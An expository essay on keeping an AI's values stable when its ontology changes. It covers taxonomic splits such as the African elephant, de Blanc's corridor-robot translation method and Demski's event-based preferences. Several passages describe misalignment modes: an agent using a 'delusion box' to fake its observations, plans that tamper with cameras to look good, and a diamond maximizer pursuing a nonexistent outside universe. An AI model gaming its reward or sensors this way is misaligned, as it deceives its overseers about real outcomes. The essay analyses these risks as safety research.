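# Keeping an AI's Values Stable When Scientific Categories Change

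## How a value can depend on a scientific category

Many goals and laws use scientific categories. A conservation treaty names a species, and a programmer may give an AI system a goal about diamonds or persons. Scientists keep revising these categories after a goal or law is written, so whoever carries it out has to work out what it now applies to. AI researchers treat this as the problem of keeping a system's values stable while its picture of the world improves. Taxonomists and conservation lawyers deal with a similar problem under other names.

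The African elephant is a recent example. Until 2021, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species, treated all African elephants as one species and rated it Vulnerable. Genetic research then persuaded its experts that there were two. IUCN's *African elephant species now Endangered and Critically Endangered* (2021) announced separate ratings, with the worse one for the forest elephant. CITES, the treaty that regulates international wildlife trade, still listed a single species under the name *Loxodonta africana*, which in the new classification refers only to the savanna elephant. A customs officer who read the treaty using the new classification could have concluded that it no longer covered forest elephants, even though people still cared about protecting them.

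### World-models, ontologies and utility functions

In this literature, an agent is anything that acts towards a goal, whether a person, an organisation or a program. Its world-model is its internal account of what exists and how those things behave, which the agent uses to predict and plan. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes how an agent built on a language model can maintain a world-model that persists throughout a task. At each step, the agent copies the part it needs, such as the relevant facts and available tools, and reasons with the copy. If an observation contradicts the copy, the agent corrects the copy and updates the world-model to match. The paper bases these corrections on a standard theory of belief revision (AGM, named after its three inventors), which governs which statements an agent accepts or gives up. The theory takes the language of those statements as given.

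That language comes from the agent's ontology, the set of objects, properties and states in which it expresses its world-model. Pärnpuu (2016) points out in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* that philosophers use the same word for the study of what reality is like, whereas computer scientists mean only the way a particular system represents things. Two biologists can share an ontology and still disagree about how many elephants live in Gabon. But if one recognises a single African elephant species and the other recognises two, their ontologies differ, even if they agree about every individual animal.

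A utility function assigns each possible state or outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. If O₀ is the set of states in the agent's ontology, the function is U: O₀ → ℝ, and the agent picks actions that lead to high values of U. Real agents seldom have such a function written out in full. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that nobody could specify a complete one, since no physical computer could go through all the possibilities and rate them. The idea is still useful here because it makes it easy to see how an agent's values depend on its ontology, since U is defined only for states in O₀.

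Treaties and people have no U, so we also need a looser term. A value concept is any concept that an agent's goals or duties refer to, so its boundary affects what the agent does. "African elephant" is a value concept for the customs officer.

### Ontological crises

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, coined the phrase "ontological crisis" for the situation in which an agent has replaced the ontology its goal refers to. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, illustrates it with a household robot that collects spare change. The robot's world-model contains everyday objects with shapes and colours, some high-school physics and a little psychology for the people and pets. A prankster replaces this model with one based on modern particle physics. The new model is more accurate, but the robot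 crashes because its utility function takes a list of objects as input and now receives particles. In the notation above, U is a function on O₀, but the robot's states now belong to a new ontology, O₁.

A crash is fairly harmless. Pärnpuu reproduces a ranking by the AI-risk researcher Stuart Armstrong, who saw no danger in an agent that could no longer make sense of the world. He saw the most danger in an agent whose new utility function resembled the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would have trouble noticing the change. Armstrong was judging imagined agents, and his ranking is not based on experiments.

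A goal about the outside world has to be stated in some set of categories. Designers could try to avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, for example as a reward signal to maximise, since the inputs stay the same when physical theory changes. De Blanc rejects this approach because the builders care about what happens in the world, the signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

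Those categories can change in five ways, which later cases often combine.

- Splitting replaces one category by several. Taxonomists divided the red panda into two species, and a notice from the Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt (2026), a regional authority in Germany, names the newly separate *Ailurus styani* among the animals under the strictest protection.
- Merging replaces several categories by one. Botanists folded the succulent genus *Avonia* into *Anacampseros*, and the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) …/… of XXX amending Council Regulation (EC) No 338/97* (2026), a draft, deletes the old name.
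- Moving a boundary transfers members from one category to another. The same draft takes *Anacampseros* out of the plant family Portulacaceae and puts it in Anacampserotaceae.
- Discovering what something is made of leaves the members alone and changes the account of their parts. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives the carbon atom as an example: a nucleus with six protons, then protons made of quarks, then perhaps something unknown beneath the quarks.
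- Sometimes nothing turns out to answer to the concept. Pärnpuu imagines a program with the goal of locating the author's sister, when the author has no sister.

A commenter on Dai's post argues that an unreal category is much harder to handle than one that is merely not fundamental. If diamonds are real, they can be described in terms of deeper physics, however hard that description is to find, and the goal can be restated in those terms. The missing sister has no such description. The program can either drop the goal or look for what its author wanted from having a sister, and knowing more physics would not help it choose.

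### Translating a value and extending it

The translation question is which things in the new model correspond to those in the old one, and evidence bears on the answer. If the agent has a map φ: O₁ → O₀ from new states to old ones, it can keep using its old utility function U by giving each new state *s* the value U(φ(*s*)). De Blanc's paper proposes a way to compute such a map from the structure of the two models. The translation was easy for the elephants. *Taxonomy and nomenclature of African elephants (Loxodonta spp.)* (2025), a paper by the CITES secretariat, calls the science unambiguous: all African elephants had belonged to the old species, and the two new species are the only ones in the genus *Loxodonta*.

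The valuation question is how to treat cases that never arose under the old concept. CITES rules on live exports from some southern African elephant populations refer to destinations within "the species' natural and historical range". When CITES recognised one species, that range included both forest and savanna. After the split, someone has to decide whether a place counts if only forest elephants ever lived there. The secretariat read the rule as referring to the savanna elephant's range, and expected some uncertainty about where that range had been in a few places. The question is harder for conservation budgets. An official quoted by IUCN welcomed the separate assessments because they let people tailor conservation to each species. The single rating had given no reason to favour either one, so a donor who simply cared about African elephants now has to decide whether to favour one, and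 the original concern does not settle that.

A good translation can hide the fact that nobody has decided whether the two new species are worth the same. If φ maps both to "African elephant", then U(φ(*s*)) values them equally everywhere, including in a choice between them. Because φ must have an output for every new state, the new cases get a value by default.

Examples in the AI literature tend to make the valuation question look easier than it is. Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that writers usually pick crises that humans would want to resolve in a moderately obvious way. The comments on Dai's post include a less obvious case, in which someone wants to give everyone's views equal weight in a vote, and then it becomes possible to upload minds to computers. If one voter can become a thousand identical programs, knowing exactly which programs exist doesn't settle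 how many votes they should get.

### What could stay fixed

A value and the word for it can change independently. If the members of CITES had adopted the new classification but kept only the name *Loxodonta africana* in the listing, a literal reader would have concluded that the forest elephant was unprotected. De Blanc likewise requires that a translation not depend on the labels given to states. A fixed list of members would not solve the problem, because elephants die and calves are born. The list also would not determine the number of protected species, which rose from one to two without any animals being added. It would also preserve any mistakes made in compiling it.

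Freezing the ontology also limits an agent, which cannot learn very much if it cannot revise its categories. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that categories can go out of date without any scientific discovery. When millions of people write with AI, the difference between human and machine authorship becomes an ethical question that did not exist when developers encoded "honesty". A fixed encoding stops fitting in this case because the world has changed, whereas in the elephant case it stopped fitting because biologists changed how they describe the world.

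One candidate for what should stay fixed is the concept's referent, the actual things it picked out. According to a LessWrong page on the "ontology identification problem", a name for much the same difficulty, the agent should keep optimising "the same external facts" while its representation of them changes. This leaves open what ties a concept to one set of facts and not another, and philosophers have rival theories about that.

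Another candidate is the concept's role in the old model, meaning what the agent used it to predict and how it connected to the rest of the model. De Blanc's method preserves roles because it compares the structure of the two models. The CITES secretariat gave weight to something similar when it wanted the programme that monitors elephant killing to keep analysing its data for the whole genus, because governments relied on the long-run trends.

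The reasons for caring might matter instead. Under CITES, before a name change can go through without a formal amendment, officials have to consider whether it would alter the scope of protection, whether it would add species, and whether it would keep the original intent of the listing. The first two considerations concern the referent, and the third is close to a question about the reasons for caring.

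In the elephant case, all three candidates implied protecting both species, but in other cases they can give different answers. Pärnpuu supposes, for the sake of argument, that someone who lives an ecologically careful life to slow global warming learns that humans barely affect the climate. The person may carry on out of respect for the environment. Pärnpuu counts this as keeping the goal and giving it a new basis, but someone who thinks the reasons must stay fixed would have to call it a new value that happens to recommend the same behaviour. Pärnpuu adds that people usually have several reasons for what they do, so an aversion to stealing would probably survive the loss of any one of them. An AI with a single explicitly written goal may have no other reasons to fall back on.

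### How people cope with new physics

Physics has given people a new model of the world, much as the prankster gave the robot one, but people mostly carry on as before. Dai's explanation is that we "keep our ontologies intact and utility functions unchanged", and add rules of thumb for using the new physics in limited circumstances. The everyday model divides the world into Self, Other People and Dumb Matter. It treats pain more or less as a tag attached to a person, and a mind can be selfish just by treating the object labelled SELF differently from the rest. People can therefore care about pain or themselves without specifying which patterns of particles make up a pain or a self.

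This is an armchair observation, which Dai qualifies with "as far as I can tell", but it is plausible for ordinary life. One commenter remarks that learning that apples are made of atoms doesn't make them harder to eat. Another argues that everyday values already refer to the real world. On this view, perception turns the world into an everyday map, and judgement turns that map into a value. Together they assign a value to the world itself, so nothing has to be rewritten in terms of particles.

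That reply works as long as perception gives people a clear everyday model of the world. Dai expects the human method to fail in a future where people have unusual mind architectures, run as vast numbers of copies or merge into groups with no clear boundaries between individuals. The everyday model has no settled way to count persons in such cases. The human habit therefore shows that an agent can predict with a new theory and go on valuing with an old one, at least for a while. It does not show that people have solved the translation question, or that a principled answer exists. Dai takes seriously the possibility that there is none, since evolution put human world-models together piecemeal. An AI could also keep one model for valuing and another for predicting, but its designers would have to keep translating between the two as the predictive model changed.

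It is also unclear whether people have come through many real crises of this kind. LessWrong's reference entry on the subject gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear human example. Dai doubts this, because removing the gods leaves Self, Other People and Dumb Matter as they were, which is a small change compared with replacing all of them with particles. A commenter replies that the effect on values could still be enormous, since someone who had ranked God's displeasure above every other consideration would be left with only the considerations they used to ignore. The size of a change in ontology is therefore a poor guide to how much it will change an agent's behavior.

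### Four questions for every case

Each case below covers what people or programs valued, how the classification changed, what the value attached to afterwards, and who or what decided. In the elephant case, governments had agreed to protect a species from trade, and geneticists gave reasons to divide it in two. The protection then moved from the species to the genus. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 2 December 2025* (2025), the new entry on the treaty's strictest list covers all *Loxodonta* species (*Loxodonta* spp.) and keeps the old exceptions for savanna elephants in Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe. However, permits have to name the species, and exporting countries should assess the harm from trade for each species separately.

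IUCN's specialists recognised two species of African elephant in 2021. A scientific committee of CITES endorsed the split but left the wording of the list to the governments. The African countries where elephants live agreed on a text, and the full conference adopted it on 4 December 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Daily report for 4 December 2025*, 2025).

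## A robot whose corridor turns out to be longer

A robot believes it is in a corridor with four locations in a row. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to go past either end. Its sensors show whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between, so the two middle locations look the same. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations.

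De Blanc uses this small ontological crisis to test a general method for translating goals. Intuitively, the robot should go to the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc also allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that it might stop one step short, since the corridor is longer than it expected. The method must work from the two models alone, without a programmer specifying which new location is the old right end.

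### From new states to old ones

Both of the robot's models are finite state models, which have a finite list of hidden states that the agent does not observe directly. At each time step the agent acts, and the model moves to a state that depends on the action, the previous state and chance. The agent then receives an observation that depends on the current state and chance. This is still a standard setup. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, builds a world-model from the same two parts, a rule linking hidden states to observations and a rule for how actions change the hidden state.

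De Blanc writes these rules as matrices. Each action *x* has a transition matrix Tˣ. Each column of Tˣ stands for a current state and lists the probability of each next state. In the four-location model, the second column of the matrix for "left" has a 1 in its first row, because moving left from the second location leads to the first. The output matrix A has a column for each state and a row for each sensor reading, and in this model its two middle columns are identical. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. Both models have the same actions and readings, which de Blanc treats as fixed features of the robot's body.

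The map φ takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states, so in this example it is a matrix with four rows and five columns. To value a new state *s*, the robot averages the old utilities using those probabilities:

(U∘φ)(*s*) = Σᵢ φ(*i* | *s*) U(*i*)

If a new state corresponds with probability 0.7 to an old state worth 1, and with probability 0.3 to an old state worth 0, it gets a utility of 0.7.

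De Blanc sets three requirements for φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that their states match one to one with all the same probabilities, φ should be such a match. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should be close to such a match. The last requirement matters most in practice, because a new theory rarely has exactly the same structure as the old one. De Blanc expects near matches to be available because both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other. That expectation is reasonable for a corridor that gains one location, but less safe for de Blanc's other example, in which an agent has to keep a region at a set temperature. The agent understands temperature as the movement of atoms, then adopts a quantum model that may not include atoms.

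### Scoring a translation

To find φ, de Blanc borrows the idea of bisimulation from computer science. Two models bisimulate each other if either can stand in for the other when making predictions. Suppose the robot needs to predict the result of moving left from some location in the new model. It could translate that location into the old model, predict the move there, and translate the result back. If the translation is good, this should give nearly the same prediction as using the new model directly. Translating back requires a second map, which de Blanc calls φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. The same test applies with the new model standing in for the old. The translated states should also give nearly the same expected sensor readings, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

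"Close" needs a measure, and de Blanc uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which says how badly one probability distribution Q approximates another, P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₖ P(*k*) log(P(*k*) / Q(*k*))

It is zero when the two agree and infinite when Q rules out something that P allows. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns, with the model's own matrix as P and the detour as Q. The best φ and φ⁻¹ are those that minimise the total:

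Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The paper prints extra factors in the two sensor terms, which give matrices whose dimensions do not match. The version here follows its prose.

In a LessWrong thread, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an early reader asked why de Blanc had chosen this divergence, whose value changes if P and Q are swapped. The asymmetry matters less because the total includes a term for each direction of translation and so treats the two models alike. But de Blanc gives no argument that this measure is better than others, and calls the method ad hoc. Another reader thought that choosing an ontology involved so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature".

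### What the robot does

De Blanc searched for the best maps by hill-climbing, in which a program starts from random values and makes small improvements until it can find no more. The program can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so de Blanc ran it ten times and kept the best result. Each column of this table shows which old locations a new location corresponds to.

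| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each end of the new corridor corresponds to the same end of the old one, and the new middle location corresponds to about half of old location 2 and half of old location 3. Since only old location 4 had any utility, the translated utility function assigns 1 to the new right end and 0 everywhere else. The robot therefore walks to the right end of the longer corridor, as intuition suggests.

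The fit is imperfect in the middle. If the robot moves left from new location 3, it always reaches new location 2. Predicting the same move by way of the old model gives that outcome a probability of only about 0.36 and gives the left end about 0.51. These predictions would be poor for navigation, but the robot can plan with the new model and use φ only to work out its goals.

The goal was also easy to translate, because the robot can see when it has reached the right end. Only old location 4 produces the "right end" reading, so any map that sent new location 5 elsewhere would score badly on the sensor terms. If the goal had been to stand at old location 3, the same φ would give utility 1 to new location 4 and about 0.5 to new location 3. This compromise is defensible, but it is much less obvious that the programmer wanted it. Here a scoring rule determines which new location gets the value,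 and a person can check the result only if they already have an opinion about the right answer.

### A staircase in place of a slope

The corridor gained only one location, but in 2013 a critic of the method considered a larger refinement. An agent starts with a model of a line with positions 0 to 9 and values each position at its own number, so it wants to reach the far end. It then learns that the line has a hundred positions, 0 to 99. The obvious map from the new positions to the old ones drops the last digit, so that 47 becomes 4. Under the resulting utility function, the agent gains a whole point by stepping from 89 to 90 but nothing more by going on to 99. A utility function that rises steadily with position *x*, such as *x*/10, seems closer to what the agent wanted.

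The critic's remedy is to start with a prior over utility functions, which is a judgement, made before looking at the case, about which ones are more plausible. The agent then picks the most plausible function whose average over each group of ten new positions equals the old utility. (*x*/10 doesn't meet this condition exactly, because its average over the first ten positions is 0.45, not 0. Subtracting 0.45 everywhere fixes that without changing any preference.) The prior might favour functions that change little between neighbouring states, or functions that a short program can compute.

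This moves the difficulty into the prior. Suppose designers make a robot risk-averse about one resource, so that it prefers a certain gain to a gamble with the same average. The robot later discovers a second resource that nobody had thought of. The critic holds that there is no predetermined right answer about whether the robot should be risk-averse about that one too. Designers who do not consider the question may get a robot that behaves in ways they did not expect.

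One commenter replied that de Blanc's φ is stochastic, so the staircase need not appear. If position 47 corresponds to old position 4 with probability 0.7 and old position 5 with probability 0.3, it is worth 4.3, and probabilities that shift gradually along the line produce a slope. φ can express such a slope, but de Blanc's criterion chooses φ for its predictions, regardless of how smooth the resulting utility function is. Even a smooth U∘φ also has an upper limit, because an average of old utilities never exceeds the highest of them. If the agent discovered something far better than anything in its old model, U∘φ could not rate it above the best thing in that model.

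### Two states that the score cannot tell apart

The requirement that names make no difference leads to a harder problem. Suppose a robot looks after a sealed crate that contains either an original painting or a perfect forgery, and the other picture is in a storeroom. The robot can wait or exchange the two pictures, and its sensors give the same reading in either case. It assigns utility 1 to having the original in the crate and 0 to having the forgery there.

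The robot now adopts a new model, which describes the pictures by their chemistry and again has two hidden states, *s*₁ and *s*₂. Waiting leaves the state unchanged, exchanging the pictures switches it, and the sensors still cannot tell the two states apart. One map matches *s*₁ with the original and *s*₂ with the forgery, and another does the reverse. Both reproduce every prediction exactly, so both get a perfect score of zero. But if the robot is 90% sure that the crate is in state *s*₁, the first map implies that it should wait and the second that it should exchange the pictures. Hill-climbing would settle on one map or the other depending on its random starting values.

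The same thing happens in larger models. Let P be the matrix that swaps two old states with identical dynamics and observations. Then PT₀ˣP = T₀ˣ and A₀P = A₀, so replacing φ with Pφ and φ⁻¹ with φ⁻¹P leaves every term of the score unchanged. But it swaps the two states' values in the translated utility function, so predictive structure alone cannot determine these values. Averaging the two maps would not help, because it would give both states a value of 0.5 and the robot would no longer care which picture was in the crate.

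A record of how the agent got from one model to the other could break the tie. De Blanc's critic made a related point, that a scientist who finds evidence for a new theory usually learns at the same time how it corresponds to the old one. Special relativity, for example, came with a rule for combining velocities, and the biologists who split the African elephant knew which animals had belonged to the old species. A robot with a reliable record of which picture it had packed would have similar information, but de Blanc's score does not use it.

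### Goals about percepts

A goal about percepts, the agent's inputs, would need no translation when the agent's model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealisation of a general agent, has such a goal, which is to maximise a reward that arrives with its observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to a wide class of utility functions over its whole history of actions and percepts.

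Some of the hypotheses that AIXI considers stop making predictions after a finite number of steps. One interpretation is that the agent might die at that point, in which case the designers still have to decide how much a history that ends there is worth. Another is that the hypothesis leaves the agent ignorant of what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the points where predictions stop tend to correspond to a real chance of death.

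The more serious objection is that a goal stated purely in sensor readings cannot favour the original painting over the forgery, which produces the same readings. An argument by Ring and Orseau, described in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), gives De Blanc's worry about manipulated signals a more exact form. It concerns a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the box exists and works, and let *r* be the average reward it could earn without the box, on a scale where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least *p*, and not using it is worth at most *rp* + (1 − *p*). If *r* is 0.8, the box is the better choice once *p* exceeds about 0.83, and the agent can bring *p* as close to 1 as it likes by exploring. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs.

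Hibbard proposes that the agent learn a model from its history and compute utility from the model's states. An agent that cares about a particular person would start with specifications such as a name, an address and some photographs, and look for a match in its learned model. An agent built to make diamonds would do the same with a description of diamond. The agent no longer gains anything by faking its observations, because it cares about what its model implies is really there. But if nothing in the model matches the specifications, the agent fails or has to keep searching. It therefore still faces the translation problem, but must translate the designers' descriptions instead of the old states. Hibbard supports the approach with two simple examples but does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

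### Preferences about events

De Blanc and Hibbard both attach utility to the states of a model. Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues that preferences need not attach to complete states of the world. He rejects a view he calls reductive utility, in which a world is a full physical configuration of the universe and a computable function gives each world a number. Someone who values beauty would then need a utility function that could detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks, and would need a different one if a later theory replaced quarks with something else.

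Demski's alternative draws on work by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker in the 1960s. In their framework, an agent has preferences about events, which are propositions it can think about, such as "there is a table in this room". Tables and quarks have equal standing, since the agent infers both from experience. No event has to describe the world completely, and the agent can always add more detail. Its values only have to be coherent. If an event E can happen with or without A, then

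U(E) = P(A | E)·U(E∧A) + P(¬A | E)·U(E∧¬A)

Here P(A | E) is the probability of A given that E happens. The value of an event is the average value of the ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities. In an example from *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a later defence of the framework, someone who prefers one museum to another should rank "I will visit one or the other" between the two.

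An agent that values events does not crash when it learns about atoms. It adds propositions about them and can go on valuing tables as before. It can also have preferences that no computable function of whole worlds could represent. Demski imagines a button that is worth 10 if the agent ever presses it and −10 if it never does. A program that searched the entire future for a press would run forever if there were none. But the agent doesn't need to examine a complete future. It can start with a probability of one half that it will ever press the button, spread over the coming days, and lower this as days pass without a press. With Demski's numbers, the probability falls to a third after one day and to a ninth after three.

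The framework still needs something like φ. If *s* is a state in the new model and the *i* are the old states, coherence requires that U(*s*) = Σᵢ P(*i* | *s*) U(*s*∧*i*). The probabilities P(*i* | *s*) serve the same purpose as de Blanc's map, and the agent has to get them from somewhere. If the new details don't affect value, so that U(*s*∧*i*) = U(*i*), the result is exactly U∘φ, but the agent can decide that they do. The framework separates how to translate states from how to value them more clearly than de Blanc's method does, although it resolves neither question.

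London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, study the valuation question for splits, using the same framework. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and at first each sees only the options of dividing it or fighting over it. On reflection they find that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind, so one way of dividing the orange suits both better than a generic split. London and Mohseni require the old value of an option to equal the average value that the agent expects its versions to have after reflection. An option worth 10 might therefore divide into two equally likely versions worth 10 each, or into versions worth 16 and 4. They prove that reflection has a positive expected value if it uses up nothing of value and the agent thinks the versions might differ, because the agent can then choose the better one. The proof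 covers new distinctions that subdivide an old option, but a reclassification that cuts across the old boundaries would need a further rule.

Concepts that turn out to refer to nothing are harder still to handle. The formula for U(E) uses probabilities conditional on E, which are undefined when E has probability zero, so it gives such an event no value. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* counts it as an advantage that the agent never has to rank things it considers impossible. But the program looking for a sister who does not exist loses the propositions its goal was about, and the framework does not determine what the program should want next.

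Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Demski's essay, agrees that the problem of ontology is real but finds only a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify what language the propositions are in and how observations change their values. Kosoy also doubts the computability argument. If a randomly chosen computer program determined when someone pressed the button, no computer could calculate the probability of a press. She suggests leaving the utility function in the everyday ontology and letting the agent learn microscopic physics as a more detailed account of how everyday things behave.

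Demski replies that people do not have a single everyday ontology. An economist may think about welfare in terms of individuals and their satisfaction, while a hippie thinks about good energy and being on the same wavelength. Someone who sees value in both pictures cannot just mix them in some proportion, because they are largely about different things. Demski thinks that reconciling them takes philosophical work, and he sees no reason to assume it will ever produce a fixed list of things for a utility function to be about. Kosoy questions why an AI should reconcile them at all. She would treat human preferences as changing over time and have the AI learn how they change, since she sees no reason to expect principles of rationality to settle the matter.

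## Diamonds and warmth: values stated in physics that proves wrong

De Blanc's method starts with two finished models and looks for a map between them. Designers who give an AI a goal have only the first model, and its physics may be wrong in ways they cannot foresee. The diamond maximizer is a thought experiment about this problem, from a page on Arbital, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky set up for discussing AI safety. Pärnpuu attributes the page to Yudkowsky, who led research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

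The task is to write a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond seems to have an exact definition, the number of carbon atoms that share electrons in covalent bonds with four other carbon atoms, so designers don't have to define concepts like happiness or fairness. The task also assumes that the program has unlimited computing power, runs on a processor that nothing outside can tamper with, and meets no other agents like itself. Designers who cannot specify even this goal probably cannot specify a more complicated one.

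Two difficulties remain. The first, which Arbital calls the unknown substrate, is that the designers may not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of. The second, the unknown representation, is that even designers who know exactly what diamond is may not know where to find it in the agent's model.

AIXI shows how hard an unknown representation can be to interpret. Its hypotheses are computer programs that predict its inputs from its actions. Designers can interpret a program's output, because it has to match the data from the agent's webcam, but they have no general way to interpret the program's internal workings. Arbital describes a hypothetical program that predicts well by simulating a vast universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and works out what the webcam will show next. To count diamonds, a utility function would have to decode that universe, find the civilisation,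 and read its thoughts for something resembling the concept of diamond.

Neural networks raise a less exotic version of the problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a model that has learned to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. A search then uses the model to find actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The designers would see only attractive pictures, even though the model may contain the information that the cameras were tampered with.

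### An agent that can imagine only atoms

One response is to restrict the AI to hypotheses that its designers can read. Suppose the designers know the physics of about 1900 and don't know that atoms have nuclei. In their notation, each atom is an object with a type number and a list of the atoms it bonds with. Carbon is type 6, so counting diamond means counting type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. The designers then build a version of AIXI, which Arbital calls AIXI-atomic, that considers only simulated universes written in this notation. The counting rule therefore works on every future that AIXI-atomic can consider.

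The designers first have to patch the physics. Classical theory predicts, for example, that a hot object radiates unlimited energy at short wavelengths, so they add special rules until the simulations reproduce everything they have observed. They also have to tell the agent where it is. Each simulated universe contains a single computer on which the agent runs, and a fixed rule converts the simulated light that hits the computer's webcam into predicted webcam data.

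The agent gives every atomic universe a starting probability and adjusts these probabilities as its observations come in. It then chooses the action *a* with the highest expected amount of diamond:

EU(*a*) = Σₕ P(*h*)·D(*h*, *a*)

P(*h*) is the current probability of universe *h*, and D(*h*, *a*) is the amount of diamond that universe would contain within some period if the agent did *a*. As long as the evidence looks classical, the most likely universes resemble the one the designers believe in, so the agent should start making diamond.

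Then AIXI-atomic observes the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. A human physicist would conclude that atoms have parts, but AIXI-atomic has no hypothesis in which they do. It does have many hypotheses that contain computers, and a computer built from classical atoms can simulate quantum physics. The simplest atomic universe that fits the evidence therefore contains an enormous computer, which simulates a quantum world and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. This hypothesis seems silly to us, but it predicts the experiments correctly, so more experiments of the same kind won't give the agent a reason to reject it.

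If that hypothesis were true, the mines and laboratories in front of the webcam, and any diamonds in them, would be data in the enormous computer's memory. Under the counting rule, they would contain no carbon. Real diamond could exist only in the universe outside the simulation, so the agent tries to increase the amount of diamond there. Arbital does not guess what the agent would do to achieve this. Unlike Dai's coin-collecting robot, the agent doesn't crash, but keeps using its unlimited computing power to plan for an outside universe that does not exist.

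The designers would not fix this just by letting the agent believe in quantum physics. Suppose its hypotheses include quantum universes, but the counting rule finds no type-6 objects in them and returns the same constant for each. If the evidence leaves a probability *p* that the universe is atomic, the difference in value between two actions *a* and *b* is

EU(*a*) − EU(*b*) = *p*·[D̄(*a*) − D̄(*b*)]

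where D̄ is the average amount of diamond across the atomic universes. The constant has cancelled out, and *p* changes the size of the difference but not its sign. Even if *p* is one in a billion, the agent ranks its actions exactly as AIXI-atomic does. Arbital sums up both agents as caring only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon.

Writing today's physics into the agent would avoid this particular mistake, but people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and there may be something underneath them. A practical agent would also need more than one level of description. It might think about wings when designing an aeroplane, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when designing a reactor. It could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered any new physics, and a utility function tied to the old representation would then no longer pick out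 diamonds. Arbital's page reports no formal proposal for reasoning about probabilities across several levels, even one that assumes infinite computing power.

### Whether carbon-14 counts

The designers wanted the agent to rebind its value, or attach it to objects described in the new ontology. When it discovered nuclei, it should have concluded that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and kept counting. According to Arbital, nobody has a candidate formula for doing this in general. De Blanc's score is an attempt at such a formula for small models, but it needs a second model, which AIXI-atomic never forms.

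Even an agent that adopts nuclear physics has to choose how to translate "type 6". Most carbon nuclei contain six protons and six neutrons. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons, which make it heavier, but it forms the same kinds of bonds. A diamond made of carbon-14 is as good as any other if the agent translates "type 6" as "six protons", but worthless if the translation is "six protons and six neutrons". The designers expressed no preference because their physics did not include neutrons.

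A translation that preserved the concept's role in chemistry would include carbon-14. The things the designers had called diamond are a less helpful guide, because natural diamonds contain about 1% carbon-13, which has seven neutrons, but are so old that practically all their carbon-14 has decayed. The decay also gives the agent a practical reason to avoid carbon-14, since half of any amount turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years and a diamond made of it will not last. But that does not settle whether such a diamond has any value in the meantime.

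Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning whether we should care a lot about chimpanzees. People are used to valuing whole human minds, and then they learn that minds have parts. Chimpanzee brains resemble ours but have smaller frontal cortexes. Chimpanzees can plan and empathise, but they lack recursive language, in which phrases can contain further phrases. Even if everyone agrees on these facts, anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities is also deciding, perhaps without noticing, whether chimpanzees count.

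The page calls the chimpanzee and neutron cases exactly analogous, and in both the facts leave a question of value open. However, people could wonder how to treat chimpanzees without knowing any neuroscience, so that question doesn't depend on a change of ontology as the neutron question does. People can also consult many other values when they think about chimpanzees, while the diamond maximizer values only the amount of diamond. The page suggests first working out, as a separate problem, how an agent could rebind its value to carbon-12 as if there were no other isotopes. The agent would then need a way to recognise doubtful cases and ask about them.

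### Finding diamond in a changed model

One proposed remedy is to restrict the agent to models with readable categories, in a language that can still account for any pattern of inputs. Arbital mentions dynamic Bayesian networks, which represent the world as variables that influence one another over time. Designers could then at least ask what caused a picture on the webcam. They would hope that the most probable model already had diamond as a category, which they could find in a list. But if the language has no natural way to describe the real environment, the best model may be a network that simulates some other program. The designers would then have repeated the mistake of AIXI-atomic in a richer language.

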